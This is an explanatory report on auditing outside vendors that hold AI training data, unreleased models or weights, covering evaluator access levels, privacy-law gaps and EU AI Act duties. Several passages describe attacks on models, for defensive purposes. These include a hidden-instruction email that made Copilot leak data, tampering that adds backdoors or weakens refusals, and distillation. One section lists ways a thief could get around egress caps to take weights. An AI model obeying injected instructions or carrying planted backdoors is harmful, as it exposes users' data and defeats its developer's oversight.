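# Auditing outside vendors that handle AI training data or model weights

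## What outside vendors can reach, and what an audit is

Companies that train large AI models buy examples and ratings from data labellers, rent machines from compute providers, and let outside evaluators test their models. In this report, a vendor is any outside organisation with access to a developer's training data, models or weights. The developer is the company that trains the model and needs those assets protected. A vendor audit is an evidence-based check of a vendor's security against stated criteria, made by someone who did not build or run the controls.

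A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, usually many billions of them, stored as files. Anyone with those files and the matching software can run the model without the developer. They can also retrain it to answer requests the developer trained it to refuse, and the developer cannot remotely disable their copy.

### One model, from data to release

A developer collects text, code, images and other material, then trains a network on it for weeks or months using thousands of specialised processors. Some developers own the machines, but many rent at least some of them. Rented machines also run the finished model for customers, so the compute provider is often involved for longer than any other vendor. Training software saves the model at intervals. Each saved version, called a checkpoint, contains a full set of weights, so one training run can leave many files worth stealing on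 the provider's storage.

Labellers do most of their work after this first stage. A labelling firm recruits people, including programmers, doctors and lawyers, to write sample answers, pick the better of two answers, or grade an answer against a list of criteria. The developer trains the model further on what they produce. Labellers need instructions, and anyone who reads them learns which skills the developer is working on and what it counts as a good answer. The answers labellers grade often come from a model the developer has not yet released.

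Evaluators test checkpoints for dangerous abilities, deceptive behaviour and weak safeguards. Until recently, outside tests often ran on the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had only one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

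Some evaluators now stay at AI companies for months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would work inside OpenAI for four months, across training, testing and internal use. For security purposes, such a team resembles contractors more than it does an evaluator with a week of access, whose account should expire when the week ends.

Each vendor has its own suppliers. A labelling firm may find its workers through a recruitment agency and run its tasks on another company's software. A compute provider may lease space from a data-centre owner, and an evaluator may keep its test transcripts on a rented cloud server. These suppliers are called fourth parties, and the developer has no contract with them and may not know their names.

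### What each kind of vendor has

A vendor's "access" can mean four different things. The vendor may have training data and grading instructions. It may be able to query an unreleased model, which means sending it prompts and reading the answers. It may be able to modify a model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Or it may have a readable copy of the weights, meaning files it can open and load rather than encrypted files whose key is kept elsewhere.

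| | Data labeller | Compute provider | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and grading instructions | Yes, for its own projects | On its machines, often in encrypted storage | Usually a summary; more for some teams working inside the developer |
| Querying an unreleased model | Often, through a rating tool | Not part of the service | Yes, if testing starts before release |
| Modifying a model | Not directly, though its labels shape the training | Not part of the service, though control of the machines may make it possible | Sometimes, by fine-tuning through the developer's interface |
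| Readable copy of the weights | Rarely | Often | Rarely |

Most labellers and outside evaluators do not hold weights, but compute providers often do. Labellers and evaluators typically work through a web page or a programming interface, which sends prompts and returns answers while the weights stay on the server. The server needs the weights in its memory, in usable form, to produce each word. Encrypting the disk therefore protects a stored file but not a running model. Someone with enough control over the machine can in principle read what is in memory, unless the processor has a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data hidden even from whoever runs the machine.

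Compute providers can often, but not always, reach a developer's training data or model weights. If the developer owns its servers and rents only floor space and electricity, the landlord has physical access to the machines but no login. A cloud company that manages the servers has much more access. The contract presumably forbids its staff from looking at the developer's data or weights, and the audit has to find out how that ban is enforced.

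The bottom row of the table does not rank vendors by how much they matter. Charnock and colleagues place the details of how a developer selects and filters its data, including its use of human data contractors, in the most sensitive tier of information it might give an evaluator, because competitors could copy the methods. As of January 2026, they found no frontier developer that appeared to have given evaluators more than the minimal tier of information about training data. But a labelling firm gets some of the sensitive material on the first day of a project, because it needs it to do the work. Even a vendor that can only send prompts can save the answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation, which copies some of the first model's abilities without its weights.

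### The access levels, and what they leave open

The EU code asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't say concretely what that means, so Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale with three levels of access.

- AL1 is black-box access: the evaluator queries the model and sees only what comes out. That can include several checkpoints, the model's written reasoning, and versions without refusal training or with the safety filters off. The developer adds basic facts such as the system prompt (the standing instructions the model runs under) and the topics it excluded from training.
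- AL2 adds partial access to the model. The evaluator can fine-tune it, change how it picks its words, and see the probability it assigned to each word. The developer also describes its own test methods in detail.
- AL3 is white-box access: the evaluator can read and change the model's internal activity while it runs, fine-tune it towards any objective, and inspect the safety filters directly. It also receives full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

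The levels cumulate, and all of them assume at least 20 business days. They measure how much an evaluator can do and learn. (RAND's Security Levels, a separate scale, grade how well the weights are protected.)

A developer might go beyond AL1 because testing from the outside misses things. No evaluator can try every prompt, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. But deeper access also reveals more about the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees word probabilities may be able to work out parts of the model's architecture, and that white-box access could in the worst case help someone recover weights. They think developers can limit most of these risks by running the tests on site or through an interface, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers.

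Two sources describe AL3 differently. Charnock and colleagues' table lists internal activity, gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) and filters under AL3, but does not mention a copy of the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence institute RUSI, restates the same scale but includes full access to the weights in AL3. A contract that grants "AL3 access" therefore does not settle whether the evaluator may take away a copy of the weights. The auditor should ask whether the vendor can load the weights on a machine that the developer does not control.

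According to Hurel and colleagues, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023 without restricting access to the underlying model, software and data. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, at which point no access level could have helped.

### Evaluator access in late 2026

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, recommended in *Third-Party Assessments* that assessors get only the minimum information necessary and that developers protect training data and weights. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not publish.

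Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, adds that the six researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

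OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on the evaluation. Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, which probably means reading their internal activity. The access OpenAI describes goes well beyond what the industry body recommended fifteen months earlier.

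The word "checkpoint" doesn't establish whether an evaluator receives the weights. A checkpoint is a set of weights, but "access to a checkpoint" can mean either a file the evaluator can open or a model the evaluator can only query. In both the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements, evaluators work largely on the developer's equipment or premises. Anthropic's evaluators use its laptops, and OpenAI's work in what *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls a secure on-site environment. This suggests that the developer keeps custody of the files even where an evaluator can read them. An auditor should confirm this from the system's permissions rather than the announcement.

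The term "employee-like" needs the same treatment. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. These critics worry that the assessors will see too little to judge OpenAI, while a security auditor worries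 that they will see too much. Both need a list of what each person can open.

### Three checks that share a name

People use "third-party audit" for three different jobs, and a report on one of them is poor evidence about the other two.

A model evaluation examines the model itself, for example whether it can help someone build a weapon and whether its safeguards hold under attack. The Frontier Model Forum divides such work into confirming the developer's own tests, applying independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Its report explicitly excludes wider auditing.

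In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit of the developer as rigorous outside verification of its safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They want it to cover governance and information security, including model theft, and they grade the confidence it gives on four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4, a different scale from AL1 to AL3). They say AAL-1 is the peak of current practice and nobody can yet carry out the top two levels. Some existing work comes close to this kind of audit. METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how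 well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

A vendor audit examines the outside firm. It checks who at the labelling company can export the grading instructions, whether the compute provider's technicians can reach a running server, and when the evaluator's accounts expire. Safety tests of the model don't cover these things, so a model can pass every one while a labeller's former staff still have working passwords. An audit of the developer comes closer, since it may well cover how the company chooses and supervises its vendors, but confirming that a developer has a vendor policy doesn't check the vendor itself. Brundage and colleagues warn against what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part and draws conclusions about the whole. Their warning is about isolated tests of models, but it applies equally to an auditor who finds the developer's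 own network in good order and concludes that the weights are secure when they are running in another company's building.

An organisation can be both an auditor and a vendor that should be audited. METR, for example, evaluates models and reviews developers' claims, but it also has access to unreleased models. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in 2026, though it believes no sensitive information was exposed.

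### Who can carry out a vendor audit

The developer can audit the vendor itself. It knows what it sent to the vendor and which accounts it opened, and it has logs of every query that went through its own systems. It also knows best what the asset is worth. But inside the vendor it can see only what the contract allows, which will rarely include records involving the vendor's other customers, who may be the developer's competitors. The developer also has a commercial reason to be lenient with a supplier it cannot quickly replace.

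An outside firm, such as an accountancy or a security consultancy, can examine shared systems and several customers' records under a duty of confidence, then report its findings without revealing the details. Vendors get assurance reports this way, such as SOC 2 reports, which they can show to all their customers. The scope of these audits can be too narrow, because whoever commissions the work usually chooses which systems the firm examines, and a firm that knows office networks well may never have checked where a model checkpoint goes when a training job crashes.

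Where the law gives it the power, a public authority can demand documents and enter premises without anyone's consent. It can also compare vendors that would never show each other their records. Its powers are limited to its legal mandate and usually to its own country, which matters when the labellers work in one country and the servers are in another. Some public bodies that work on AI don't have these powers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, the US centre under voluntary agreements with developers, but this role gives neither of them a right to inspect a labelling firm. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, who have legal authority to request files, METR relies on an agreement with the company it is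 examining.

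## Why protecting a model calls for a different audit from protecting personal records

Most companies learned to audit their suppliers in order to protect personal data. Their questionnaires, contract templates and certificates come from that work, and many are also useful for auditing an AI vendor. But data protection law protects people from misuse of information about them, and a file of model weights isn't a record of any particular person. An auditor who reuses a privacy checklist can get satisfactory answers to every question and still not know whether someone could copy the model.

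### Vendor audits for personal data

In the European Union, personal data is governed by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a firm that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. A developer that sends its users' conversations to a labelling firm is normally the controller, with the labelling firm as its processor.

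Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of proper security, and the two must have a written contract. Among other things, the contract must oblige the processor to:

- use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, including for transfers outside the EU;
- bind everyone who handles the data to confidentiality;
- delete or return all the data when the service ends, whichever the controller chooses, unless a law requires the processor to keep it;
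- supply the information needed to show that it complies, and allow and contribute to audits, including inspections, by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints.

The processor also needs the controller's written authorisation before it hires another processor, known as a sub-processor. The controller can approve each sub-processor separately or give a general approval, in which case the processor must tell the controller about any change so that it can object. The sub-processor takes on the same data protection duties by contract, and the first processor remains fully liable if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

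Article 28 sets no audit schedule or minimum depth. A certificate or an approved code of conduct can help show that a processor's guarantees are sufficient, so a controller may rely largely on paperwork and rarely visit.

Under Article 32, both controller and processor must take security measures appropriate to the risk to people, considering the cost of those measures and the state of the art. Examples include encryption; keeping systems confidential, intact and available; restoring data after an incident; and regularly testing whether the measures work.

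Article 33 requires the controller to notify the supervisory authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The notice should give the approximate number of people and records affected, where possible. A processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", but the article sets no limit in hours, so a vendor that quotes 72 hours as its own legal deadline has misread it.

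The deadline may change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that would require notice only of breaches likely to cause a high risk and would allow 96 hours to give it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The change isn't law yet, and as of late November negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament adopted its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

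US health law requires less of the customer. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a hospital or insurer must sign a contract with any outside firm that handles patient data for it, known as a business associate. The hospital doesn't have to monitor the business associate actively, according to the law firm Holland & Hart, but it must act promptly on any violation it learns of. The US health department treats an organisation with "substantial and credible evidence" of a violation as knowing about it. The rule itself, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, likewise makes the hospital's compliance depend on what it knew about a pattern of serious violations.

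Auditing a vendor only after evidence of a violation appears is a poor rule for model weights, because the first credible evidence may be that the model is already running on somebody else's machines.

### Who is harmed, and how much is lost

If a labelling firm loses a file of user conversations, the developer can usually work out whose conversations they were and warn those people. If a model is stolen, the immediate victim is the developer. Members of the public may suffer too if the model has dangerous abilities, but the developer can't warn them because nobody knows in advance whose network an attacker will break into with its help. WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals launched in 2023, gives some idea of what people do with weights once they have them. Hurel and colleagues report that its creator claimed to have further trained GPT-J, an openly available model that is small by current standards,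 on material about malware.

Article 33 of the GDPR covers only breaches of personal data, so it doesn't require a vendor that loses only model weights to notify anyone. A contract that takes its definition of a breach from a GDPR template has the same gap. The auditor should check that the contract's definition covers weights, checkpoints, access to unreleased models and grading instructions. The auditor should then ask the vendor's incident team whom they would phone at the developer, because a report that someone is copying a checkpoint shouldn't go to a privacy officer's mailbox.

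Regulators can compare breaches of personal data by the number of records exposed, since a breach of ten thousand patient records is usually worse than a breach of ten. That count doesn't measure the loss when a model is stolen, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, and the developer can't recall it. Some personal data breaches are just as permanent, since a patient can't replace a diagnosis. But the theft of a tenth of a patient database leaves the other patients unharmed, whereas a thief with a complete copy of the weights has the whole model. The damage then shrinks only as newer models overtake the stolen one.

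Sampling therefore works badly for model weights. An auditor of a large system will often pick 25 accounts out of several hundred, check that each has a valid reason to exist, and treat one exception as a minor finding. If those 25 accounts can read the weights, one exception could be enough to lose the whole model. The auditor should check every such account, along with every service and backup job that can open the files. This is practical if the vendor has kept the list short. If the list is too long to check in full, the auditor should report that as a finding.

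### Changed models

Article 32 of the GDPR lists alteration among the risks to consider, alongside loss and disclosure, and requires systems to keep data intact. Privacy audits usually pay less attention to alteration than to disclosure. An altered model may behave badly for everyone who uses it, whereas an altered record typically harms the person it describes.

Hurel and colleagues distinguish tampering with a model's weights or safety controls from jailbreaking, in which a user words a prompt to get around the model's safety training. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged and its effect ends with the session, whereas tampering makes a lasting change that reaches all later users. An attacker might weaken the model's refusals or add a backdoor. Because outside tests can miss a backdoor, a vendor can't show that a model is unaltered just by running it and getting normal answers.

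The auditor has to check the model file itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an industry checklist, includes a check that weights and checkpoints are signed, kept under version control and validated before use. It is written for audits of companies that build models, but the same check works at a vendor that stores or runs one. Before handing over the weights, the developer computes a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes. The auditor compares it with the hash of the file that the vendor's servers load. A matching hash on the stored copy is weaker evidence, because someone may have changed the model between storage and the server.

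Comparing a model's hash with the approved list proves very little if the same administrator can edit both the weights and the list. The comparison also can't detect poisoned training data, because the poisoning corrupts the model before anyone signs it.

### Leaks through permitted use

A clerk who looks up a patient's file sees that patient's data, but someone who only queries a model may copy some of its abilities through distillation, which Hurel and colleagues count as a form of model theft. They cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated querying of OpenAI's models to build its own. As they describe it, OpenAI alleged abuse of its interface but not illegal or improper access.

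Someone can copy a model's abilities through its answers while the access log shows nothing wrong, because every query comes from a valid account with permission and no file leaves the server. A privacy auditor who checks whether anyone could get in without authorisation will correctly find that they couldn't. The auditor also needs to know how many queries each account may send, whether anyone adds up the totals across accounts, and what the vendor does with the answers it receives. An evaluator may legitimately send huge numbers of prompts in a week, and a labelling firm's raters may send just as many over a month, so high volume alone doesn't show misuse. The auditor has to compare the volume with what the project needed. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines are more useful here than a questionnaire about passwords because they call for API controls against model theft and for tests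 that attempt extraction.

Someone with query access to a model can do more than copy its answers. Hurel and colleagues cite work in which Nicholas Carlini and others partly reconstructed training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and other work in which researchers stole part of a language model in commercial use. Stealing part of a model this way falls far short of having the weights, but an audit still can't stop at finding that the vendor only had query access.

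Encryption protects model weights less than a privacy auditor might expect. A hospital's database can decrypt one patient's file when a doctor requests it and leave the rest encrypted, but a running model needs all its weights decrypted for as long as the service is up, which may be months. Encryption on disk and in transit doesn't protect the weights while they are in use, so the auditor should ask about the running server, including who can log in as administrator, who can attach debugging tools, and where the contents of memory go after a crash. An automatic crash report can write the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk. If the vendor uses trusted execution environments, the auditor should check whether the processor receives the decryption key only after the machine's software has been verified.

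### Attackers with more patience

Hurel and colleagues name states and competitors as the main parties likely to steal a model. States also steal personal records, and criminals would want a frontier model too, but a reasonable vendor has to plan for a different attacker in each case. Article 32 lets a company weigh the cost of security against the risk to people, and for a customer mailing list that usually means stopping ordinary criminals. A frontier model may be worth years of effort to a government, which could bribe an employee, place its own recruit inside the vendor or tamper with equipment before delivery.

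Criminals who steal personal data often try to sell it or demand a ransom, so the victim tends to find out. A government that steals model weights has good reason to keep the theft secret and use them. Five years without a known incident is therefore mildly reassuring for a payroll company, but for a company holding weights it mostly shows that nobody has announced a theft. The auditor needs to know what kinds of theft the vendor would have noticed and how long it keeps the logs that would show them.

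Staff checks also deserve more time than they usually get. Hurel and colleagues report that in 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The charges concern information about the hardware and software behind Google's data centres for training AI, which suggests that an attacker may value knowledge of how to build a model as well as the model itself. A labelling firm with no weights can hold some of that knowledge in its grading instructions.

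Hurel and colleagues caution that some of the threats they list are theoretical and that companies disclose few incidents, so the auditor shouldn't take it as established that every labelling firm is under attack by a state. How much protection each vendor needs is a separate decision that depends on what the vendor can access.

### Models that act on other systems

A stolen database does nothing until a person uses it, but a model connected to email, a web browser or a command line can take actions, including inside the vendor's network before any theft.

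In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs showed that an outside email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant leak private data to an external server. The attacker needed no password, because Copilot already had permission to read the user's files. Anthropic later disclosed that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to automate break-ins that potentially affected at least 17 organisations. In tests during 2026, models attacked real companies' systems.

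The machine that runs a model could be a source of attacks as well as a target. A privacy audit would list the people who can reach the data. An audit of a vendor that runs a model with tools should also list what the model can reach, including passwords and keys, the networks its machine can contact and the commands it can run. Someone at the vendor should be able to stop the model, even at night and on weekends, and the auditor can ask that person to demonstrate this on a test system.

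### Size, and what an egress limit can do

Data protection teams are used to reducing what they share. They send a vendor 5,000 records instead of five million, remove the birth dates and replace names with codes, and the vendor can still do its job. This doesn't work for weights, because half of a weights file generally won't run. The company instead has to decide whether to give the vendor the weights or only an interface to the model. An auditor who finds readable weights at a labelling firm or an evaluator should ask why the vendor needs them before looking at how it protects them.

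A thief has to take nearly all of a model's very large weight file, so an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network in a given time, can slow the theft. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, while ten million personal records of 1 kilobyte each take up 10 gigabytes. At 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second, the weights take 80,000 seconds to transfer, or about 22 hours, and the records take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

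| | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 trillion parameters | 1 TB | About 22 hours | About 93 days |
| Records, 10 million people | 10 GB | About 13 minutes | About 22 hours |

A limit of 1 Mbit/s gives the defenders three months to notice the theft of the model, but less than a day to notice the theft of the records. A thief can also use the records without taking all of them. One minute at that speed yields 7.5 megabytes, which is usable data on 7,500 people but less than a thousandth of one per cent of the model's weights.

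An ordinary text service can also run within the limit. At about six bytes a word, 1 Mbit/s carries roughly 20,000 words a second, ignoring network overhead, which would serve something like a thousand people reading at once. Images and video need far more bandwidth, and a big chatbot would need a higher limit, which would proportionally reduce the time a thief needs to steal the model.

An auditor should be careful with the 93 days, because there are several ways to cut it down or avoid it.

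- **Compression.** A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model can store each parameter in half a byte, which brings the time down to about 46 days. A smaller model is quicker still. One with 100 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes about nine days.
- **Several channels.** If the cap applies to each connection or each server, ten of them running together take about nine days to move the full terabyte. The cap has to cover everything leaving the protected network, and someone must add up the total over weeks, because a slow, steady transfer may never set off an alarm that looks only at speed.
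- **Physical removal.** A terabyte fits on a drive small enough for a pocket. Copying it at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, and none of it crosses the network.
- **Distillation.** A million answers of a thousand words each come to about 6 gigabytes of text, which can leave in some 13 hours at 1 Mbit/s. They leave by the route that the service exists to provide, so the cap can't tell them from normal use.

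Exceptions can defeat a cap on outbound data. Compute providers move checkpoints between buildings and make backups, and these transfers need fast connections that presumably bypass the cap. The auditor should get a list of the exempt routes and find out who can add one. With the vendor's permission, the auditor should also send a large dummy file out of the protected network to see whether the cap holds and how long it takes someone to call about the transfer.

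An egress limit is mainly a control for whoever stores the weights, usually the compute provider. It does little for a labelling firm, whose most sensitive document may be forty pages of grading instructions. Someone could transfer a file that small in a few seconds under any limit that still allowed the firm to operate.

### What carries over, and vendors that hold both

Much of a privacy audit works for models unchanged. Least privilege, the rule that people get only the access their job requires, applies to a checkpoint as it does to a medical file. Hurel and colleagues build their controls for evaluators on established principles of this kind, including access that ends on a set date. Logging also works for models, as long as the logs record reads as well as changes and the people whose actions are logged can't edit them.

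Approval of sub-processors matters in both kinds of audit, because attackers use much the same methods against suppliers whatever the supplier holds. In August 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large amounts of customer data. A labelling firm that connects a similar tool to its rating platform has the same weakness. However, the GDPR's approval rule covers only suppliers that process personal data, so the developer needs its own contract term for a supplier that stores only weights.

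Many vendors hold both kinds of asset. A labelling firm may grade an unreleased model's answers to real users' questions, and a compute provider may keep training data in the same building as the checkpoints. Both regimes then apply. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines list the GDPR, where personal data is involved, alongside export controls on sensitive models, so a single audit may have to cover more than two sets of rules.

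Replacing the users' names with codes won't necessarily take the labelling firm out of data protection law, because a firm working on the developer's instructions is a processor. According to Lewis Silkin, EU law is currently read to mean that the same coded data can be personal for the controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone.

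One visit can cover both personal data and the model, but the auditor needs a separate scope and separate conclusions for each. The inspection right in Article 28 of the GDPR exists to show compliance with that article. If a developer relies on it to examine how a vendor guards the developer's model weights, the vendor may object, with good reason. The consequences of misuse differ as well. A labelling firm that decides to train its own model on the users' conversations becomes a controller under Article 28, with a controller's duties and liabilities. If it trains on the model's answers instead, and these contain no personal data, the GDPR gives the developer no remedy, and the developer has to rely on its contract.

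The two regimes can also conflict. To catch distillation or a slow theft, a security auditor wants the vendor to keep detailed logs for a long time, including who sent which prompt. Those logs contain personal data about the raters, and perhaps about the users whose questions they graded. If the vendor holds that data on the developer's behalf, it must delete or return it when the service ends. The developer can ask for the logs back before the vendor deletes its copies, and the auditor should check that somebody has planned for this before the last day of the contract.

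## Who has a duty to audit these vendors

Article 28 of the GDPR obliges a developer to check a labelling firm that handles its users' conversations. But as of early December 2026, none of the main AI laws in force in the EU or the United States appears to require a developer to audit a vendor because the vendor holds model weights. Still, a developer that had never examined its compute provider would struggle to show that it had complied with several of these laws.

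Existing rules take three approaches. Some require companies to check their suppliers, whatever those suppliers hold. Others require developers to protect their model weights, which they can hardly do without checking whoever stores them. Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require developers to have an outside audit. How far that audit extends to vendors will depend largely on what the developer has promised about them.

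### General duties to check suppliers

Article 21 of NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires the companies it covers to manage supply-chain risk, including risk from their direct suppliers. The directive covers cloud and data-centre companies, so a compute provider in Europe may have to check its own suppliers, which are the AI developer's fourth parties. The duty is the same whether or not the servers hold a frontier model. The EU's financial-sector rules go further and require audit rights over technology suppliers, but they apply to banks and insurers, and an AI developer is more likely to be their supplier than their customer.

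One principle of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is to secure the supply chain. The code is voluntary, so no regulator can fine a developer for ignoring it. The government intends it to become the basis of an international standard, which customers could then write into contracts.

### The EU's duty to secure the model

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces the provision, which requires the company that provides such a model to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model".

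The second phrase matters most for vendors. It isn't limited to infrastructure that the developer owns, so a developer that rents machines from a cloud company, even a reputable one, is still responsible for the security of that company's building. The developer needs some basis for believing that the building is secure. An audit is an obvious way to get it, but the article doesn't require one or define "adequate". Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions model theft and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties.

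Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty covers a model before release, which is when labellers and evaluators often work on it. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that reading, the theft of an unreleased checkpoint from a labelling firm's rating tool would not put the developer in breach of Article 55. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of these models, and the word "development" would be odd if the duty began only at release. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers are contesting the Act's reach in the context of the Commission's first cases. Until a court or the Commission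 settles the point, a developer would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading and give an unreleased model less protection.

### What the EU code adds

A developer can use the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that it complies with Article 55. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Act in some other way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign.

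In Commitment 6 of the code, signatories promise adequate protection against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Each developer first sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it means to stop, who must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The code doesn't specify whether that last group includes state intelligence services. But the developer must take the model's capabilities into account and tell the Commission how its measures meet the goal. The developer may refer to RAND's scale when it does this but doesn't have to reach any particular level.

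The code's appendices are more useful to a vendor auditor, because several of the measures are impossible to carry out without the vendor's help.

- The developer keeps a secure register of every device and location where it stores the weights. If a compute provider holds a copy, its servers belong on the list.
- Weights are encrypted in transit and in storage, and the machine decrypts them only into memory that doesn't keep its contents when the power goes off. Trusted execution environments are to be used "as appropriate".
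- Only people who need to be in a data centre may enter it, and someone regularly inspects the site for unauthorised people and devices.
- The developer rechecks the list of people and software with access to the weights at least every six months.
- Employees and contractors undergo background checks if they can read or change unreleased weights, might reasonably gain that ability, or work on the systems that control access.
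- The developer checks training data for signs of tampering, which in practice includes the data it buys from labellers.

Regular site inspections are the closest thing to a vendor audit that the code requires. However, the measure doesn't specify who should inspect a rented building, so the building's owner could do it. A developer that lets the owner do the inspections should at least see the records.

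The code makes a vendor's own security a condition of the job only for evaluators. A qualified outside evaluator must have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place". The developer therefore has to judge the evaluator's security before giving it access, but the code doesn't specify whether that takes a site visit, an assurance report or just a signed questionnaire. The background checks on contractors may also apply to evaluators who work inside a developer for months, if their accounts can open the weights.

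Signatories can depart from the listed measures if their alternatives achieve the same objectives. They need regular outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, which they appear to judge initially for themselves. They include any available report of such a review in their model report to the Commission, subject to confidentiality. The review covers the developer's protections and could easily be limited to the developer's own network.

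The whole security commitment also lapses for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. As open models improve, an older model stored at a vendor can fall outside the commitment while it is still commercially valuable and secret. The code gives no method for comparing two models when each is better at some things. A contract should set its own end date for the vendor's security duties, because the code's commitment may end sooner.

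### The Commission's first requests

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the main concern was how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model. According to Euractiv's *L'UE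 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission also asked how companies protect physical infrastructure and how much access they give outside evaluators. A developer can't answer either question fully without knowing something about its vendors.

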